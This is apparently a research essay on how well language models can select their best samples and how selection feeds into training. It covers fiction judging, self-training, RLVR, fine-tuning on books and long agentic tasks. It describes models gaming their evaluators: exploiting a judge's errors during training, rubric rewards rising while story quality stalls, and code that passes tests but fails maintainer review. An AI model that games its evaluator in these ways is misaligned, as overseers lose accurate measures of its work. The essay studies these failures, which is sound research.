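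Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge. They have ruled out some other explanations but have no direct evidence of what remains. Language models proposed many of the criteria, and others came from existing guidance and community rules. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor might have written better criteria.

The gap also depends on who reads the criteria. Two people examined texts that scored much higher with the taste model than on the criteria, and they often pointed to clear writing, a twist or novelty. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them further, and a language model may not recognise them from their names alone.

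### Why writing the criteria is hard

Models also make mistakes when they write their own criteria. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compares how well models judge individual answers with how well they write the tests or answer keys that define a correct one. Models that judged programs fairly well wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, because they added requirements that weren't in the task. When they were asked to list every word that fit a given rule, they usually left some out.

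Omissions are also hard to notice. When researchers planted mistakes in answer keys and asked models to review them, the models found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check each item on a list, but has to redo much of the original work to find a missing one.

These experiments used code and word lists, and the models mostly wrote their tests in one pass without reasoning first. When the prompt stated a simple rule, the same models turned it into a working program almost perfectly. Nobody has such a rule for good fiction, so a rubric for stories may well have similar omissions. For instance, a rubric that never mentions ambiguity could look complete to someone checking each of its items.

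One remedy in the paper was to discard any test suite that rejected a solution already known to be correct. This reduced the rate of wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. A fiction editor could similarly discard any rubric that gives low marks to stories readers already admire. That would remove rubrics that are too narrow, but not those that give high marks to both admired and dull stories.

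### Whose taste?

A perfect description of one reader's taste would not let a judge predict what another reader likes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven readers chose between pairs of stories. Two readers chose the same story only 53.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, and another preferred it in 37%.

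This disagreement among readers limits how often any judge can match an individual reader's preference. If a fraction p of readers prefer one story in a pair, two random readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 53.8% when p is about 64%. Even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match an individual reader about 64% of the time. If some pairs divide readers more evenly than others, the limit is lower.

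Readers agreed much more about the older stories, which differed more in quality. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored about 0.72 on the older stories and 0.07 on the new pairs. The two sets also had different readers and procedures, and some of the disagreement on the new pairs may come from fatigue or from forced choices between stories that a reader liked equally. But the contrast suggests people can agree on which samples are poor and still disagree about which is best. The finalists from a hundred samples are likely to be close in quality, so a judge might reliably find a good group even if no single story in it is the best for every reader.

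Experts and lay readers disagree in a more regular way. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares human writing with text from models given examples in their prompts. Experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, and lay readers only 44.0% of the time. Lay readers often praised writing for flowing well or being easy to follow, much as readers of the AI poems did. But both groups preferred the AI text when it came from models fine-tuned on books.

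Saakyan and colleagues looked for a similar division by having GPT-5 count original expressions and ones that did not fit their context. Experts tended to prefer passages with more original expressions. Ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site showed the same tendency, but it was weaker and statistically marginal. These users were less likely to choose passages with more ill-fitting expressions, which did not predict the experts' choices. This might reflect a difference in taste, but the evidence is indirect. The experts compared human writing with AI writing, while the ordinary users compared two AI texts, and GPT-5 was poor at finding ill-fitting expressions.

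Professional writers may not agree on details either. In the main part of the same study, usually three writers judged each expression. Each writer marked about 7% of expressions as original, but at least one writer marked 21%. That is about the total expected if no two writers had marked the same expression, whereas full agreement would have given 7%. The study reports high agreement, but this seems to come mostly from the many expressions that nobody marked.

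Readers can also use the same word for different criteria. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), how participants understood "kitsch" affected whether they found the human or the AI story kitschier. It had little effect on which story they enjoyed more, and 67% of preferences were for the AI story. A rubric instruction to avoid kitsch would therefore mean different things to different readers.

### Can a judge learn taste from people's choices?

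A judge may not need a description of good writing if it can learn from enough examples of what people choose. The taste model's results on story upvotes support this, as does the 81.8% accuracy of the best reward model on WritingPreferenceBench. Saakyan and colleagues add evidence from reward models trained to prefer experts' edits of AI text over the originals. Passages that these models scored higher had more expressions that the professional writers found creative, and more that fitted their context. One member of the team had earlier helped to train the models.

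Without special training, GPT-5 scored about four times as high as a random baseline at finding the expressions that the writers had marked as original, on a measure that penalises both missed expressions and false alarms. It also scored well above the baseline at finding ill-fitting expressions, but only about a third as high as it did for original ones. A judge of this kind might be better at detecting that a phrase is attractive than that it doesn't belong.

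Learned taste has a smaller advantage when the task is to pick a winner. Spangher and colleagues used the taste model and the criteria separately to pick the best of several stories written for the same prompt. The taste model was 6.1 percentage points more likely than the criteria to pick a story that readers had favoured (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.7 points). When the two picked different stories and one of them was the readers' favourite, the odds were 1.5 to 1 that the taste model had picked it.

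People wrote those stories, whereas best-of-n chooses among a model's own samples. The researchers also generated 18 AI stories for each prompt and compared the two predictors' rankings. The criteria ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the taste model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The taste model's picks also ranked higher under the criteria than the criteria's picks did under the taste model. This pattern held on average across the tasks they tried. Choosing by the criteria therefore seems to lose more of what the taste model has learned than choosing by the taste model loses of what the criteria measure. But no readers rated the AI stories, so nobody knows which picks were better.

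None of these experiments tested whether readers like the story that a trained judge picks from a hundred by one model. The existing results make it plausible that such a judge would pick better than a general-purpose model or a rubric. There is less reason to expect it to pick the story a demanding reader would choose, because the taste model was trained on upvotes from a large and mixed crowd. Experts' choices would be a better guide to expert taste, but they are scarcer, and the Wigleaf result suggests that a model may learn little from them.

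## How can the quality of selected samples be trained into ordinary output?

Best-of-n selection must be repeated for every request because picking a good story doesn't change the model that wrote it. Developers can also train the model on the selected samples, so that its first attempt resembles what a judge would have picked. This is the most direct way to turn an earlier model's best samples into a later model's typical output, but the later model learns the judge's mistakes as well as its preferences. Training without an automatic judge can also improve typical output, and in fiction it has produced the results that most impressed experts.

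### The training loop

Training on selected samples repeats a short series of steps.

1. The model writes several replies to each of a set of prompts.
2. A judge scores the replies.
3. The developer keeps the best replies, or rewards every reply according to its score.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kept or highly rewarded replies more probable.
5. The updated model writes a new batch, and the process starts again.

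In rejection sampling, the simpler version, the developer throws away every reply that scores below a threshold and trains the model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, low-scoring replies count too. A typical method compares each reply with the average score for the same prompt, then makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. Song and colleagues describe both versions with one formula:

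new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × w(judge's score).

In rejection sampling, the weight w is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, w = exp(score/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

This formula does not include true quality. If a judge gives its highest marks to stories with short sentences, the model learns to write short sentences, whether or not readers enjoy them. Song and colleagues show that one round improves true quality by at least the gain from selection, minus whatever the model loses by imitating the selected replies imperfectly. If the judge's picks are no better than random samples, we have no reason to expect training on them to help.

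### How far does the model have to move?

Researchers measure how much training has changed a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply the new model might give, it takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply has become, and averages this over the new model's replies. To imitate best-of-n perfectly, a model has to move by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It is also the square of the distance d in Gao and colleagues' curve for over-optimisation.

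The formula follows from ranking every reply the model could give by the judge's score. Let u be the share of replies that score lower than a given reply. That reply wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n − 1), and it could be any of the n samples drawn. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n × u^(n − 1). The logarithm of this is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the average of the whole expression is log n − (n − 1)/n. Tied scores make the distance smaller.

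The distance of 3.6 nats is for the whole reply. Over a story of 1,000 tokens, it averages less than 0.004 nats per token, so a model could in principle write at its best-of-100 level after very slight changes to its word-by-word probabilities. But the multiplier n × u^(n − 1) is never more than n, so a story that the model writes once in a million attempts would still appear at most once in 10,000 attempts after the model learned to imitate its best-of-100.

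Repeating the loop multiplies the effect. If a model learns to write its best-of-10 every time, the best of ten samples from the new model is equivalent to the best of 100 from the original. A third round raises this to 1,000, and the three rounds together need only 30 samples per prompt. This assumes perfect imitation and a judge whose ranking stays the same. Under those assumptions, the judge's errors build up just as quickly, so a judge that becomes unreliable at 1,000 samples could start to do harm after three rounds of ten.

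### Why self-training stalls

Song and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using school arithmetic problems. Each model judged its own solutions, trained on those it accepted, and repeated the process. The self-selection gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models. When the 7-billion-parameter model used a cruder method, labelling solutions without explaining its reasoning, the gain nearly vanished after one round.

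After one round, the two smaller models improved in accuracy by more than selection could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the format that the benchmark required. Someone who compared only the scores before and after training would have mistaken this for better arithmetic.

The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model could not identify rare correct answers, so its self-training favoured common wrong ones.

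A formula by Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, helps to explain why the gain disappears. When a judge picks the better of two samples,

gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill,

where skill is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. Suppose two stories typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 65% of the time. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. Training can reduce either factor. Samples become more alike, and once the obvious mistakes are gone, the remaining ones are those the judge tends to miss. If the model learns to exploit the judge's errors, skill becomes negative and each further round makes the output worse.

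A better judge can restore some of the gain. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models check one another's arithmetic. A 72-billion-parameter judge raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 25 points, but with the roles reversed, the small judge lowered the large model's accuracy by 4 points. A developer training a small model can use a larger one as the judge, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

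### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a model's answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks to train models, and it has greatly improved their reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR gives models new abilities or makes existing successes more frequent. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, code and problems that include images.

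The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Luck does not seem to explain this, since the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest arithmetic questions it had solved and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

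If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model's occasional successes are an excellent predictor of what RLVR will make typical, because RLVR adds little else. But much of what the base model could do never became typical. They tried six training algorithms, and each left the trained model's single-attempt success rate more than 40 points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised coverage at every number of attempts they tested.

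Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what this means. RLVR typically draws about eight samples per problem. If one is right, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't increase coverage, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. A problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a success in fewer than 1% of batches of eight, so training rarely has a correct solution to reward.

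Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. In another experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong. With no correct samples to reinforce, training could only make the wrong ones less likely, yet coverage on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

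Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found signs of new abilities in a model that could search a collection of documents. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that each required two searches, then counted the test problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Test problems (100 of each) | Base model | After training | Gained | Lost |
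|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The training included no mathematics, so the first row indicates roughly how many problems are gained or lost without any real improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. The split for both kinds of search question combined is 10 to 2, which would occur about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that the model gained something. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly made the model favour strategies it already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues describe.

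Other recent work is also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved arithmetic by changing which outputs a model favoured, not how it represents errors internally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both single-attempt accuracy and coverage with 256 attempts in three families of models. The training first gave the model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond its limit, so the new solutions may have come from the teacher. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that protects rare successes. Most of its benefit came from problems the model would otherwise have lost the ability to solve, and the paper argues that solving new ones still requires something more, such as distillation, search or tools. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models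 beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A model with a 1 in 1,000 success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises the rate to 1 in 10, one researcher could call this a new ability and another a more frequent success. The distinction matters even less for long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts, but if training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. For practical purposes the ability is new, because sampling would almost never have found the original success.

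Standard RLVR seems mostly to make fairly common successes routine. It occasionally enables a model to solve a problem that had seemed impossible for it, and it loses some of the rarest successes. A correct answer that a model produces once in eight attempts is therefore a much more reliable indication of what it will produce after RLVR than one it produces once in a thousand. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so the balance of gains and losses may be different in the largest systems.

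### A direct test in fiction

Motwani and colleagues tried the loop on short stories, with the model as its own judge. They first checked whether Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters could pick their better stories. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and chose the story that won most often. The researchers treated GPT-5.2's judgments as the true measure of quality. By that measure, the chosen stories were better than stories generated without selection, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of samples and was larger for the larger model.

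They then compared ways of using this ability in training. In the usual approach, a judge scores each story against a fixed rubric, and the score is the reward. The reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model stopped improving within a few hundred steps, at around 55% to 65%. The trained model repeated phrases more often than before, and some of its stories contained stray non-English text.

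Rubric Curriculum RL makes two changes, the first of which is to replace scores with comparisons. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for each criterion is the share of the other seven it beats. Scores can drift upwards until every story gets full marks, but the average share of wins is always one half, so the judge still has to distinguish between stories.

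The second change is to introduce the criteria gradually. Training starts with whether the story follows the prompt, and every 100 steps it adds another of 13 criteria, such as plot, character, subtlety of theme and, last of all, originality. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on single criteria for longer, performance on the chosen criterion kept rising but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to get the benefit of each one before over-optimisation sets in.

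The next table shows how often stories by the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat those by the untrained one on two benchmarks, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Scores, changing criteria | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Comparisons, changing criteria | 73.9% | 69.3% |

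Most of the improvement in win rates came from the comparisons. Each FictionBench run covers only 40 pairs of stories, so the further 4.3 points from changing the criteria could easily be due to chance. Changing the criteria did help preserve variety and let the model keep improving for more than 1,000 steps. But the results varied with the order of the criteria. Models trained with three random orders won between 74% and 81% of comparisons on FictionBench and between 51% and 72% on Creative Writing V3. The model with the lowest win rate on Creative Writing V3 also had the highest overall rating there, which suggests the measurements are noisy.

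Three human annotators also preferred the trained model's stories. Each compared 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story, and on average they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was much lower in the study of reasoning models' stories, where two readers agreed 53.8% of the time.

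The 70.5% win rate is about what readers could have achieved by choosing the best of two or three stories from the untrained model. If someone with consistent taste picks the best of n stories, that story beats a fresh one from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 stories is equally likely to be the best. This is 67% for two stories and 75% for three. The real improvement is probably somewhat larger than this comparison suggests, since disagreement among readers pulls any win rate towards 50%. Still, a reader's favourite out of 100 stories would win 99% of the time, so training brought only a small part of the quality of the model's best stories into its typical output.

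The trained model was also compared with a weak opponent, the same small model before training. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model from 12.1% to 40.0%, so the larger model's ordinary stories still won more often. The human test included no stories by people. Larger models gained more from training, and win rates over their own untrained versions rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, but Motwani and colleagues did not try any model close to the size of a leading one.

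Motwani and colleagues describe the annotators as native English speakers and professionals who had "engaged with creative writing". That could mean novelists or editors, or people with much less experience. The result therefore shows that a few careful readers preferred the trained model's stories, but it is weaker evidence of how literary critics would judge them.

Using GPT-5.2 as the measure of true quality is a more serious weakness. On LongJudgeBench's fiction pairs, the model judges tested agreed with people only 51% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.2's win rates for the trained model were close to the annotators', which supports using it to compare the two models. But no human readers checked the earlier finding that Qwen3 models can pick their better stories. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 may share preferences that human readers don't, in which case GPT-5.2 would rate the picks higher even though they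 were no better to read. Other model judges also favored the trained model less than GPT-5.2 did. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred its stories 59.2% of the time, and gave them slightly lower marks than the untrained model's when scoring stories one at a time.

The method uses no human ratings or stronger model during training, but it uses human knowledge, because the researchers supplied the 13 criteria. When those criteria run out, the limits that stopped Song and colleagues' models may apply again.

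### Training on books

A model can also learn to write better from examples of good writing, without anyone scoring its samples. In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to give higher probability to each next word in a text. A book's writer and editors have already judged its sentences by deciding which to keep.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* tested this with 28 trained writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, notes on the author's style and a detailed description of what should happen. The writers had no time limit. Each model wrote one passage per author, so the writers were compared with unselected output.

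For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the author's books and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. They kept the passage that the model would later imitate out of the training data. Three of the trained writers and five lay readers then judged each pair of passages without being told which one a person wrote, and the majority decided.

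| Majority preferred the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' strong preference for human writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the same reversal in a larger analysis with 516 general readers. After fine-tuning, an expert had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for its quality. The odds of choosing it were 1.87 times the odds of choosing the human one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02, where 1 would mean no preference. The quality advantage is therefore real but uncertain in size, and the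 advantage in imitating style is much larger.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing chatbot habits. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to dislike the prompted passages that looked most like AI writing, and clichés explained some of this. The link between looking like AI writing and being disliked was much weaker after fine-tuning. Results did not depend on how much an author had written, and fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author. This may be because GPT-4o had already learned much about literary prose in pretraining, and a fairly small amount of further training was enough to bring it out.

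The two conditions differed in more than training. The prompted condition covered 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned one covered 30 living authors and only GPT-4o. The comparison with the human writers was also uneven, because the fine-tuned model had trained on the author's complete works and the writers had 20 excerpts. The writers were also imitating someone else, so the experiment does not show that readers would prefer the model to these writers' own best work.

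The passages were at most 450 words long and the prompt supplied the events, so the experiments tested style and sentence-level skill, but not whether a model could invent a plot or develop a character. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. They also acknowledge that the models of the time could not write long narratives without human help. Expecting good novels from these results requires assuming that a model can keep up this quality while managing a story over hundreds of pages.

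Imitating good examples doesn't always help, either. After Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their search model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, it could no longer solve 7 of the problems that required dependent searches, and it newly solved only 3. Imitation may be better for teaching a model an author's style than for teaching it to work through problems on its own.

### Curated samples in later training data

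People can also feed selected samples back into training without intending to. Someone who asks a model for ten poems and posts the best one online has carried out a small best-of-n selection, using their own judgment instead of an automated scorer. If a developer later collects that page for pretraining, the next model trains on the chosen poem but not the other nine.

Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that if people pick outputs according to a consistent preference, and developers repeatedly retrain a model on the picks, the model's outputs move towards what people prefer. The training needs no scores or rejected samples, because publishing only the good samples in effect serves as the reward. As in other versions of the loop, the model learns the preferences of whoever did the picking, including their biases.

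This result is theoretical, and real training data is much messier. People post large amounts of AI text that nobody has selected, and the curators want different things. Curated poems are a tiny part of a model's training data, so they may hardly change its typical poem unless developers give them extra weight. For example, the small amount of GPT-2 output in GPT-3's training data probably did almost nothing to improve GPT-3's poems.

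A small generation-verification gap, meaning that a model gains little by selecting among its own samples, therefore limits how much the model can learn from its own judgement, but not how much it can learn from a stronger model, books or people's choices. If a model can't pick its best story, there is good reason to doubt that it can train itself to write such stories routinely, but not that its successors will write them. Those successors may also improve in ways that the earlier model's best samples did not suggest. For example, GPT-4o's prompted passages gave experts little reason to expect that the same model, after $81 of training, would write passages they preferred to their colleagues'.

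## Why is selection harder when a task takes hours or weeks?

The passages in the book experiments were at most 450 words long, so a reader could compare several of them in a few minutes. Large programs and research projects can't be compared that quickly. Each attempt takes longer, so there are fewer to choose from, and a long task gives more chances for a mistake that ruins the result. An expert may need hours to judge the finished work and may have to wait months to learn whether it succeeded.

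### A few expensive attempts

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first.

At that rate, 100 attempts at one problem could take 4,000 chip-hours. A developer who can run only four attempts loses most of the benefit of selection. Even with a perfect judge, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical attempt, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100.

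A model can partly make up for this by selecting within a single attempt, because each experiment shows whether an idea is worth pursuing. Sherburn measures this skill by how much compute a model needs to match the best human attempt at a problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The baseline was also selected, since it used the best of about three experts' attempts at each problem.

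Work that takes a person a long time can be inexpensive for a model. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems with checkable answers. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with tools for searching the literature and running calculations, solved 98% of the problems for less than $3 each on average. Its typical attempt was right, so selecting among attempts could add almost nothing.

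### How errors add up

The chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
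| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that coverage is a misleading measure for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Coverage requires only one success in many attempts, but people who use agents usually need every step to work. Brooker prefers pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed.

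The table also shows why the best of a few attempts at a long task can be weak evidence of what later models will do. A model with a 0.1% chance of completing a task will almost certainly fail all four of four attempts. If its successor raises the success rate per step from 50% to 95%, the new model will usually complete the task, even though nobody saw the old one do it.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody fixes a mistake. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors. If an agent gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 95%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 8%. But one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step, so failures come in clusters.

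A model needs far fewer tries when each step is checked as it happens. In the ten-step task, where each step has a 50% chance of success, a program that checks each step immediately lets the model retry that step until it succeeds. Each step takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes about 20. If the only check comes at the end, the model needs 1,024 complete attempts on average, or more than 10,000 steps.

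Checkable steps also make training easier. Eight attempts at the whole task will almost never include a success to reward. Eight attempts at a single step will almost always include both successes and failures, so a developer who can reward individual steps may be able to raise typical performance quickly.

### Recognising a good step

Many steps have no such check. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that drawing more samples doesn't by itself make a good step recognisable. In its example, a model chooses among M options, all sound except one, and proposes each equally often regardless of which is bad. With 100 options, 99% of its proposals are sound, but even a million samples contain no information about which option to avoid. A judge that sees only the proposals can't reliably do better than guessing.

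A judge who can't tell good options from bad will rarely go wrong on a single choice if 99% of the options are good. Over 100 such choices, the chance of avoiding every bad option falls to 37%. To do better, the judge needs evidence from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows the subject.

A check on the finished work may not help in choosing between options early in a task. For example, a test suite can show whether a complete program works, but it can't run on two rough designs in the first week of a project. A team could build both designs and test them, but testing every combination of ten such decisions, with two options each, would require 1,024 complete programs.

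The same paper also has an encouraging result. A judge that is only slightly better than chance can become reliable through repetition. At each step, the system draws k proposals, each sound with probability α. It asks a critic about each proposal m times and discards any that the critic rejects. The critic never rejects a sound proposal and rejects an unsound one with probability β each time. The system then compares each remaining pair r times, and each comparison favours a sound proposal over an unsound one with probability 1/2 + σ. The chance of a bad step is then at most

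(1 − α)^k + k² × (1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²).

The first term is the chance that no proposal is sound, and the second limits the chance that the system picks an unsound one when a sound one is available. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, each critic check catches half of the unsound ones, and comparisons are right 60% of the time. With 10 proposals, 10 critic checks on each and 101 comparisons per pair, the chance of a bad step is at most 1.4%. The chance of failing a task is at most the sum of the chances of a bad step at each stage, even if the steps affect one another. The system would therefore complete a ten-step task at least 86% of the time, compared with 0.1% without selection.

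This could take up to about 4,600 judgements per step, which is practical only if each judgement takes little time and compute. The theorem also requires the judge to be better than chance on every pair of a sound and an unsound proposal, with errors that are independent across repeated judgements. Repeating judgements doesn't help if the judge is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Real judges often behave more like this. On MATH-500, for example, taking the majority of nine judgements hardly improved selection.

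Selection can still recover much of the improvement available from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of problems in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0% of problems, and their selector chose a correct one for 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible improvement. The selector chose among complete solutions, so this result doesn't test step-by-step selection.

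Judges also did better when they knew more about the project. The researchers gave the judge extra information about the surrounding code while keeping the same set of solutions by Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The judge's accuracy in comparing a right and a wrong solution rose from about 54% to 59%, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 24% to 40%. A long project has much more context than a small repair, so a judge would have to read more to judge well.

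### Changes that pass the tests but not the reviewer

All of these SWE-bench results count a solution as correct if it passes the tests. Maintainers, the people who look after a software project and decide which changes to accept, require more than passing tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by five models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

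The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because expert review is this noisy, METR divided every approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

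Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Drawing more samples and keeping one that passes doesn't solve this, because unacceptable changes can pass too. Good changes rarely failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

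METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The tasks were also small. Human solutions in METR's sample changed an average of 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about projects that take weeks.

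Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. The benchmark, released in June 2026, grades each change on whether a maintainer would accept it into the project. A change that passes the tests can still fail, for instance because it is fragile or alters files it shouldn't. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours creating tasks. They wrote a rubric for each task, with criteria such as whether a change behaves correctly and whether it breaks existing features. This takes at least 800 hours of expert work at the start, but the rubrics can then be used to grade any number of attempts.

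Similar problems appear outside programming. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing a research project is harder still, because the judge has to predict how the work will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks fails against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

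At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, others made the same choice only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the team kept only judgements made with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of its labels.

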